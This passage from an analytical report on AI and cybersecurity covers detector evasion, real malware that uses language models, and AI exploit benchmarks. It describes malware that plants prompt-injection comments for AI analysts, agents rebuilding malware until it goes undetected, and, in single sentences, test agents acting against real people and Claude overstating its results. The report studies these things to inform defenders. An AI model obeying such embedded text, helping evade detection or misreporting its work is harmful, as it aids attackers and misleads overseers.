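| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with a round of hardening each time | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did almost nothing to prevent evasion. Hardening stopped this attacker but did little for accuracy on new malware, and ordinary updates gradually removed the protection. Only the last treatment did well on both accuracy and resistance to evasion. Update speed therefore matters to defenders at least as much as robustness, since a hardened detector that no longer recognizes current malware is of little use.

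The attack success rates in this table are probably too low, however, because the attacker learned its strategy once and never adjusted it to the updated detectors.

### Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Researchers should test a defense with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break it by someone who knows how it works. Passing a test against an older attack shows only that the defense stops that attack. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that kept its original strategy evaded the hardened detectors 0.1% of the time. When they trained the attacker against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time, and 91.3% of the time when it used code fragments that the hardening had not covered.

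Herzog and colleagues gave an attack full access to several published detectors designed to be robust. It evaded SEC-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin, and LSE-Forest, which was designed to withstand small changes, 100% of the time. It evaded RAMDA, a neural network, 64% of the time. Only the monotonic designs resisted it completely. When the researchers applied the monotonic constraint only to the last layer of a neural network, the attack succeeded every time, because added features could still lower the values reaching that layer. The constraint had also lowered the network's F1 by 20 points.

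A proof that a detector resists certain changes to malware reduces the need to test it against adaptive attacks but doesn't remove it, because attackers can look for changes the proof doesn't cover. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks broke most of the published language-model defenses tested.

### Lessons for defenders

- **Train on varied attacks, for many rounds.** McFadden and colleagues' hardening experiment supports this well for Android. Jurečková and colleagues' Windows results agree, but with only about 50 malicious test files per family they are weak evidence.
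- **Expect hardening to wear off.** New code fragments undid most of the protection in McFadden and colleagues' experiment. The exact rates are uncertain because they did not run the altered apps.
- **Use a monotonic model beside an ordinary one.** Incer and colleagues' combined classifier kept nearly all of the ordinary detection rate. Evidence from real use is weak, because it consists of Microsoft's own figures.
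- **Check whether an attacker can lower the features.** Gimenez and colleagues' monotonic network did worse than an ordinary one on unsuitable features. The test was small, with 200 files and a minute per attack.
- **Keep simulated attacks realistic.** Tong and colleagues' cheap simulation protected structure-based detectors well only after they stopped it from changing what the malware needs. This evidence is limited to old PDF files.
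- **Do not rely on guarantees against small changes alone.** The 128 bytes that Huang and colleagues could guarantee are far fewer than an attacker can add.
- **Update often, and harden at each update.** Incer and colleagues' aging classifiers and McFadden and colleagues' three-year test both support frequent updates. The case for hardening each time is weaker, because the attacker in that test never adapted.
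- **Distrust robustness figures that come only from old attacks.** In Herzog and colleagues' comparison, detectors designed to be robust failed against an attacker who knew the model.

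## What has been observed of attackers disguising malware

Criminals and spies were disguising malware automatically long before language models could write code, and they seem to have rarely used the search methods that researchers developed. Since 2025, security companies and AI developers have published evidence that some attackers use language models to disguise malware. The evidence comes from incidents and product records, which can show what attackers tried but rarely how often it worked.

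### Packing and mutation before language models

The most common disguise is packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts, so a static detector scans mostly scrambled data. Packing a program again with a different key gives the file a new fingerprint, and software can do this as fast as victims download copies. By the early 1990s, virus writers were also sharing tools that varied the restoring routine. Many of the unique malicious files that Kaspersky counted in 2020 were probably versions of a much smaller number of programs.

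Packed contents look almost random, which a detector can measure. But makers of harmless software also pack their programs, to save space or deter copying, so a detector that blocked every packed file would raise many false alarms.

Skilled groups also wrote their own tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the usual cycle in espionage, in which a group built custom malware, used it until defenders could recognize it, and then had to build a replacement. Each new signature therefore made more work for the attackers, even though it stopped only one version.

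Attackers can pack malware or rewrite it by hand without knowing how a learned detector works. One source on whether they have gone further is *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), for which Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed machine-learning developers and security staff at 28 organizations. Twenty-five of the organizations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems, and some interviewees saw attacks on these systems as a problem for the future. This is weak evidence about attackers, because an organization that cannot spot such an attack could suffer one without knowing.

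In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and companies published *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which combines a review of recent academic papers with three case studies from practice. The title refers to the gradient attacks common in laboratory work. One case study examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. The pages that fooled it mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Nothing about these pages required a search against the model, though a finished page does not show how its maker arrived at it. Phishing pages are also not programs, so they are only indirect evidence about malware.

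Attackers may have needed only simple methods, since an ordinary self-extracting archive hid the 2020 contest files better than the winners' changes did.

### Malware that uses a language model

Google can observe attackers both by investigating intrusions and by running Gemini, a family of language models that some attackers use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced that attackers were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google had seen three of the five families it described in live operations, but the family built to rewrite itself was still experimental. The table adds three families from Google's reports of February and May 2026.

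| Family | Reported | What AI had to do with it | Did this serve to hide the malware? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | A model rewrites the program's code | Yes | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | November 2025 | A model writes scripts that steal and encrypt files | Not its main purpose | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | A model writes commands that collect documents | Not its main purpose | Used against Ukraine |
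| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | AI tools on the victim's computer search for passwords and keys | No | Used |
| FRUITSHELL | November 2025 | The file contains text aimed at AI analysts | Yes, from AI analysts | Used |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | A model writes the code for the next stage of the attack | Yes | Probably a proof of concept |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | A model wrote harmless filler code | Yes | Used against Ukrainian organizations |

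PROMPTFLUX requests new versions of its own code from Gemini, so that signatures of the old code no longer match. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour, but its author had disabled the function that would install the new code and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network.

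In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE, malware that Google had first seen in September 2025. HONESTCUE requests part of its code from Gemini and runs that code in memory, so a scanner that checks files on the disk doesn't examine that part. Google suspected that a single developer or small group with modest skills was behind it, partly because one VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different versions. The report found no state-backed group achieving "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

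The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a simpler use of AI that had reached real targets. Intruders with suspected links to Russia attacked Ukrainian organizations with CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs padded with AI-written code that does nothing for the attack. CANFAIL contains comments, written by the model, that mark certain blocks as unused. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

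These attackers added filler to their programs, as many laboratory attacks and Skylight's Cylance bypass did. The developers could use the model once, before the attack, so the finished program did not need to contact it. Monotonic detectors are designed to withstand this kind of padding. Google does not report whether the filler got either program past a security product, so we know that attackers adopted the method but not whether it worked.

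Malware that queries a model during an attack depends on somebody else's service. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX, which would have cut it off from its source of new code. But an attacker can avoid one company's controls by choosing another model. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google attributes to the Russian state group APT28, used an openly available model through the hosting company Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials.

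### How much of it reaches victims

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much AI-related malware gets beyond laboratories. It collected 405 files from its own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research, and included any file in which AI played a part in the malware, its delivery or its branding. These criteria were broad enough to include programs that secretly mined cryptocurrency and whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in their file names.

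The team then searched the company's records for these files. It found 12 of the 405 (3%) in records from customers' computers covering December 2024 to June 2025, and about 15 to 20 in records of files that customers' security products had sent in for analysis from June 2024 to June 2025. Palo Alto's software raised alerts for all 12, and Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

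Most of the other files were researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies used to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Many of the demonstrations attacked only the developer's own machine or private network addresses. Some included a ransom note with a Bitcoin address from which nobody could have collected the money.

Unit 42 counts seven of the 12 files on customers' computers as versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, though its list of files includes an eighth. Several research groups believe an AI model partly wrote FunkSec. Its developer built the seven versions in six days in January 2025. Unit 42 sees this pace as a sign of AI assistance, but a programmer can rebuild a program several times a day without AI. The other four files were an installer posing as a recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, a password stealer, and a file that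 imitated part of a security product.

The recipe app spread furthest, reaching more than 50 organizations. It carried a valid digital signature from a registered company, which at first kept static detection from flagging it. Behavioral checks then flagged it because few other programs at those organizations came from the same signer and because its contents looked almost random. After a final check in a cloud sandbox, the security software blocked the file. Attackers were already obtaining such signatures before language models.

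Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how authors write malware but not how the malware behaves, so existing defenses still catch it. The data support this only weakly. If the 12 files were independent tests, detecting all 12 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. But defenses tend to catch or miss versions of the same program together, and with only five separate programs the limit rises to about 45%. Unit 42 also identified the files by their exact fingerprints, so it would not have found versions that attackers had altered for particular victims. The customer records end 14 months before publication, before Google had seen HONESTCUE.

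Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that the security company's staff had tagged as involving AI. The review confirmed only 34 of them. Another 25 were harmless AI programming tools that had set off behavioral alarms, and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword. Analysts added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38.

In 35 of the 38 cases, attackers exploited AI products or their popularity, mostly by offering fake versions of programs such as Claude. In the other three, attackers appear to have used AI as a tool. One used an AI coding assistant, under human direction, to develop and test software for evading detection. Another used an AI coding agent to build a custom remote-control program. That attacker got in through a computer Sophos did not monitor, and behavioral detection flagged the program when it reached a computer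 Sophos did monitor. Sophos confirmed no case of malware contacting a language model while running.

### Agents that rebuilt malware after detection

Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so it doesn't overlap with Unit 42's data. It describes an espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, that used AI agents to test its malware against security products. When a product detected the malware, the agents changed the detected parts and rebuilt it, repeating this until no product detected it. The group then prepared the new version for use in its operations. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, before Anthropic disrupted its use of Claude.

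Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable it found and "aren't typical misuse". It writes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. Its warning concerns defenders who rely on static detection alone. Anthropic does not say how many rebuilds the agents needed, how long each took, which products they evaded, or whether "undetected" included behavioral detection.

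The agents followed the same basic loop as the laboratory searches, but the group had its own tools' source code, so its agents could build a new working program each time. Many laboratory attacks instead modify a finished file and risk breaking it.

Attackers who replace detected malware faster keep it undetected for more of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor needs two days to recognize each new version and the attackers then need ten days to replace it. The malware goes undetected for 2 days out of every 12, or 17% of the time. If AI agents cut the replacement time to one hour, that rises to 48 hours out of every 49, or 98%. If the vendor also cuts its response time to one hour, the figure falls to 50%.

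This calculation covers only detection that attackers can evade by rebuilding the malware, so it leaves out behavioral checks that recognize actions the malware must still perform after a rebuild. It also assumes that attackers can deliver each new version to their victims immediately, but delivery may take longer than building it.

### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Security companies increasingly give suspicious files to language models, which summarize what a program does or judge whether it is malicious. Attackers have begun adding text to malware that is meant to influence these models. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malware sample containing an instruction to any AI model that examined it. The sample looked like an unfinished component or an experiment, and the instruction failed against some of the models that Check Point tried.

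*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports on 84 such samples, from four malware families, that Cisco's research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI systems that the script is harmless and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

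When the detector is a language model, attackers try to evade it by adding comments to the file that claim it is harmless or give the model an instruction. The computer ignores comments, so the program still works. Earlier attackers had to find content that lowered a model's score, which is harder than writing a comment. The method can work because the language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text, and may mistake part of the file for an instruction.

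Attackers can also try to stop an AI model from giving any answer. *GuardBreaker*, by the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments contained a request that AI models are trained to refuse, apparently so that a model would stop before reaching the malicious code. ESET also cites a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can process. ESET doesn't report whether UAC-0099's comment fooled any scanner.

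The best techniques Talos tested steered the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. A defender who ran two independent analyses and trusted a file only if both cleared it would be fooled about 12% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

Defenders have an advantage here that they lack against packing. Fetterman notes that the text has to be readable for the model to act on it, so a scanner can look for it too. Talos already searches for such text as a sign of malware. Fetterman recommends that AI analysis tools always treat text inside a file as evidence, never as an instruction. ESET adds that no single model should be able to clear a file on its own, and that a refusal or missing answer should trigger further checks. Like a monotonic score, these rules are meant to keep attackers from making a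 file look safer by adding to it.

### Why the accounts differ

Unit 42 and Sophos found little AI-related malware on customers' computers, and their software usually caught what they found. Anthropic described a group whose agents kept rebuilding malware until security products no longer detected it. Both accounts can be accurate, because Unit 42 and Sophos counted files and cases with a visible connection to AI. They may not have counted malware that an agent rebuilt, since it may contain no sign of the agent's work.

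Signs of AI authorship are also easy to lose. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security. Kaye looks for tidy comments, uniform log messages and emojis, but compiling source code into a finished program removes the comments. The field counts therefore probably understate how often attackers use AI to write malware, although including ordinary malware that only borrowed an AI brand also inflates them.

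Security companies also know more about their successes than their failures. Suppose 100 disguised files reach a vendor's customers. Its product blocks 80, and investigators later discover 5 of the 20 it missed. The vendor then knows of 85 malicious files and calculates a block rate of 94%, although the true rate is 80%. If investigators discover none of the missed files, the calculated rate is 100%. Unit 42 reported that its products blocked every sample. One would expect that result from excellent products, but mediocre ones with undiscovered failures could produce the same record.

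AI developers miss different things. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but it sees less of what happens on victims' computers, and it cannot see attackers who use other companies' models or run open ones themselves. Its account is good evidence that a group built such a loop, but much weaker evidence of how well the rebuilt malware performed against customers' full defenses, and it does not show how many other groups do the same.

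The publishers also have commercial reasons for what they emphasize. Palo Alto Networks sells the products that Unit 42 found sufficient. Anthropic benefits from showing that it polices misuse, and accounts of what attackers achieved with Claude also advertise its abilities. Google sells both AI models and security services. The publishers' practical advice conflicts less than their headlines. Anthropic warns against relying on static detection alone, and Unit 42 says that behavioral checks, sandboxes and static clues such as unusual signatures caught the files that reached its customers.

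## Controlled tests of AI agents that find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities

The agents in Anthropic's espionage case rebuilt malware that their operators already had. AI agents can also write the exploits that let an intruder in, and researchers have measured that skill in controlled tests since 2023. They have tested how well agents repair vulnerabilities, the flaws that exploits use, and whether agents can prove that a program has none.

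### How an exploit test works

Testers run a vulnerable program on an isolated computer, give the agent tools and a limit on time or steps, and let it work alone. Many tests use a flag, a random string that the testers hide where only someone who has broken in can read it. The agent succeeds if it submits the right string, so nobody has to judge how convincing its work looks.

A flag shows only whether an agent succeeded, and an agent can crash a program without being close to controlling it. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench to score the steps in between. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), it uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent gets a vulnerable version of V8, the patch that fixed the flaw,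 and 300 turns. A scoring program then checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers.

For the lower tiers, the scoring program runs the agent's input on the vulnerable and patched versions and gives credit only if they behave differently. For the higher tiers, it poses challenges that only someone with the required control over V8 can answer. It repeats them with V8's memory rearranged each time, so an exploit can't pass by reusing a value that worked once. The top tier is full control, where the attacker can run any code inside V8. Bugcrowd compares a model that stops at the fourth tier to a tool that finds crashes, and says people typically need years of training to get from there to the top. A new exploit that reaches the top tier earns at least $10,000 in a bug bounty, even when the flaw is already known.

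ExploitBench gives agents the patch, which makes the task easier, but real attackers can have patches too. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. The benchmark's task therefore resembles a real attack on an n-day, a flaw that has already been disclosed. Finding an unreported flaw is a different skill. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not.

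### From 2025 scores to working exploits

Agents still failed most of these tests in 2025. The best ones exploited up to 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, a collection of known flaws in real software. On CyberGym, where an agent only has to trigger a known flaw, they triggered about 20% of 1,507 flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best CyberGym score had reached 28.9% by February 2026.

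Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access largely because of the model's skill at writing exploits. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with other models on three newer tests.

| Test | What the agent gets | Limit | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in V8 | The vulnerable version and the patch | 300 turns per try | Full control for 21 flaws | None with the same agent software, 2 flaws for one model with its own |
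| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in widely used software | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Two hours | 157 exploits | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench, 12 smart contracts | The contract | Best of eight tries | $35 million in simulated theft | About $20 million for the next best |

In ExploitGym, a success counts only if the agent captures the flag through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags by some other route, for a total of 226, or 25% of the tasks. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw let them in, so the total is arguably the better measure of danger. But the testers had switched off several of the protections that normally surround this software, and the agents would probably have done worse with them on.

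Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, so the value of an exploit can be measured in dollars. Xiao, Killian and colleagues earlier reported that three 2025 models produced exploits worth $4.6 million in total, but on a different set of contracts. The newer test used only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can change the total a great deal.

A model might also have memorized some answers, since the flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public. SCONE-bench avoids this by using only exploits reported after the models' training data ended. Memorization seems unlikely in one ExploitBench case, where the public exploits for a V8 flaw worked only some of the time and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same plan privately and dismissed it as too complex. Reliability also matters because an attacker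 may get only one try before the target notices.

Swapping in a newer model can greatly improve an existing agent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the research agent cochise improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. In the malware experiments, by contrast, researchers mostly had to invent a new search method to get a better attack.

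### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit gets an attacker into one program, but an intrusion usually takes many more steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models carry out these longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, and that two years earlier the best models could barely do the beginner-level ones.

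AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two, since 6 successes versus 3 could easily arise by chance.

Both ranges were small networks without defenders, and the agents started with access to them. Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit, noted in the spring that AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include an attack route.

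On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The successful models had to find weaknesses that the testers had not planted, which is closer to a real intrusion than exploiting a flaw from a list. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result shows what the models can do, but not what a criminal could get the public versions to do.

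The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

Agents have sometimes acted outside the isolated test environment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access, as an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and resumed most of its work around the start of October.

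### Taking hacking out of the training data

Safeguards can stop people from misusing a model that its developer hosts. They don't help much once the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, because anyone can then run the model without the safeguards. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Zhuo and colleagues doubt that removing examples of exploits from a model's training data will prevent it from hacking. They argue that hacking depends on general skill at reasoning and programming, which the model keeps, and that an agent with tools can look up whatever its training left out. Attackers can also train a published model further on the missing material. Zhuo and colleagues advocate building offensive agents under supervision, so they have a reason to be pessimistic about filtering.

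Removing only part of a model's skill may not help much either. For illustration, suppose filtering cut a model's success rate on some task from 90% to 80%. The model would fail twice as often, but an attacker with two independent attempts would still succeed 96% of the time.

Filtering could still be worthwhile if it delayed attackers, who currently don't have to wait long for open models to catch up with closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites the institute's July estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

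Its newer tests fit that estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared.

### Agents that find and repair flaws

The best-known test of AI for defense is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and patch flaws automatically. The organizers planted flaws in real software. Mayoral-Vilches reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws across 54 million lines of code, at roughly $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

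These were zero-days, so an attacker who had run the same search for the same price would have had 18 flaws to exploit. Defenders benefit from a search only if they repair what it finds before someone else finds it. By early 2026, repair was lagging. Zhuo and colleagues report that the best agent scored 22.3% on SEC-bench, which tests patching vulnerabilities, and 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing ordinary software problems. They also warn that patching tests check too few normal uses of the program, so a patch that breaks something else can pass.

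While working on CyberGym's known flaws, agents also found 34 zero-days and 18 earlier human patches that had not fully fixed the problem. Mayoral-Vilches argues that maintainers now struggle more with deciding which flaws to fix first than with finding them. Even a tool that is right about only one flaw in five can overwhelm a small team if it runs continuously.

### Attackers and defenders in the same match

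Few tests set AI attackers against AI defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team ran one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. With two teams per match, there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

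| What counts as success | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender also kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

These are shares of teams, and a team counts as having patched even if it fixed only one of several flaws. By that loose standard, the defenders did about twice as well as the attackers, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The gap disappeared when defenders also had to keep the computer's services available, because agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Security staff who patch a company's servers face the same requirement, so the stricter rows are closer to real work.

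Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but the experiment is too small to establish that. Under the strictest standard, the data are compatible with attackers succeeding anywhere from 30 percentage points more often than defenders to 4 points less often. Defenders also had the advantage of an administrator's password for their computer, while attackers started with only a network address. The 15-minute matches hurt attackers too, because a long attack may not fit in that time. People sometimes had to steer the agents.

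The researchers think language models suit defense because they are better at recognizing familiar patterns than at inventing attacks. The V8 exploit that Lee and a colleague had thought too complex was written less than a year later, which counts against this view. Some of the researchers also work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of this kind. Mayoral-Vilches, also of Alias Robotics, sums up the contest in *Certifying Ghosts* by saying that agentic defenders "out-patch attackers", which is true only by the loose standard.

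That later paper also tests an AI defender on two consumer products, a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Attacks that completely took over the unprotected robots failed to do so when the defender was running. The evidence is thin, because the defender's maker ran the tests and covered only two products, but it shows a defender working on real devices.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Searching for flaws one at a time leaves a defender unsure how many remain. Formal verification removes that doubt for a specific property. Someone states the property mathematically, and a proof shows that the program always has it. A small program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, human or AI.

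Ordinary testing can't check every possible input because there are too many. A 16-byte input can take about 3 × 10^38 values, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years. Proofs avoid this problem by reasoning about all inputs together, but they have taken a lot of labor. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to check for crashes, and turned each into a mathematical statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 of these test programs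 exit normally, with no crash or memory error, on the inputs that the statement covers, all under 64 megabytes.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed. This makes sense because a proof attempt fails exactly where the program can go wrong.

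The guarantees for the 123 libraries are limited. They apply to versions compiled for RISC-V processors, which few laptops or phones use, and run in a simplified model of Linux. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs exercise, and they don't rule out flaws that cause no crash, such as accepting the wrong password.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had agents prove that the code of the Signal messaging app's main library protects messages as designed, for instance that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a proof checker verified all of them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what the code should do and how the processor behaves. That is 250 times less material, but it is a lot to review.

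A mistake in those definitions would undermine everything built on them. For example, if a programmer verifying a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing the right requirement has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving.

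Hardening a program with a proof has advantages over hardening a malware detector. A detector must judge files that attackers write, so the guarantees that Huang and colleagues proved for theirs covered changes of at most 128 bytes. A defender who owns the program can rewrite it until the proof succeeds, as Claude sometimes did. Rice's theorem rules out a method that answers such questions about the behavior of every program, but the defender needs an answer for only one. A proof also causes no false alarms. It does not protect against stolen passwords or disguised email attachments, however, and most of the breaches that Verizon counted did not begin with a software flaw.

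### What the tests leave out

Agents in these tests can usually fail without penalty. SCONE-bench keeps the best of eight tries, and ExploitBench combines several. An agent that solves a task one time in five has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries. In the repeated-attempts model described earlier, if each failure carried a 10% risk of exposing the attacker, the same agent's chance of succeeding before exposure would be 71%. At a 50% risk, it would be 33%.

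How much failed attempts matter depends on what the attacker can practice on. Anyone can install Chrome and test an exploit privately as many times as they like, so it is realistic that ExploitBench doesn't penalize failures. But an attacker has no private copy of a hospital's network to rehearse on, so the first attempt is a real intrusion. Results from cyber ranges where agents get ten clean starts are weaker evidence about that kind of attack.

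A real network may also have people watching it. An agent that scans hundreds of computers in a minute can do well on an undefended range but set off alarms at a company that monitors its network. The Hack The Box matches included live opponents, but these were only AI agents guarding single computers for 15 minutes. Security products also behave less predictably than a range, as Prinos and Brush found with Microsoft Defender.

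Real networks are larger and messier than the ones testers build. They contain forgotten servers, outdated software, and accounts that should have been closed. This could confuse an agent, but it could also give it an easier way in than testers would leave.

For defenders, the biggest omission in these tests is patch installation. A flaw counts as fixed once the new version works, but every organization that uses the software still has to install it. Faster patching by AI agents even creates a risk, because attackers can use each published patch to find a flaw that remains open on systems that haven't been updated.

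The tests can also understate what attackers could do. Testers limit the time and usually leave the agents to work alone, but a criminal group can spend weeks on one target and have an experienced hacker help whenever the agent gets stuck. Results also go out of date quickly. A few weeks after first testing Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, supplied by Anthropic, and found it more capable.

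## Incident reports of AI-run attacks on real organizations

Since late 2025, Anthropic, Google and several security companies have published reports of attackers using AI agents against real organizations. The companies learned of these attacks mostly from the attackers' accounts, tools and servers, and often know less about what happened inside the victims' networks.

### Espionage with people approving the break-ins

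In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002. The attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations in mid-September. According to Cyberwarzone's *GTG-1002*, a news summary of the case, the agent mapped each target's computers, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. It also wrote documentation for the teams that took over. People approved the use of exploits to gain initial access.

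Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring how customers used Claude, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, based on its own records, which outsiders cannot examine.

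### A zero-day that a model probably helped to write

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Criminals working together had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google reported no victims. It alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

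Google inferred with high confidence that someone had used an AI model to produce the exploit, because the script contained textbook-like explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw. It did not see the model being used. CyberScoop reports that Google is confident the model was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos.

The notes and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google points out that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic. Testing tools that look for crashes miss such errors, and language models are increasingly good at spotting them, but people find them too.

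The same Google report describes how the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published flaws and check exploits for them. Attackers who work from published flaws don't need to find new ones, and the largest known AI-run campaign also began with published flaws.

### The PaperCut campaign

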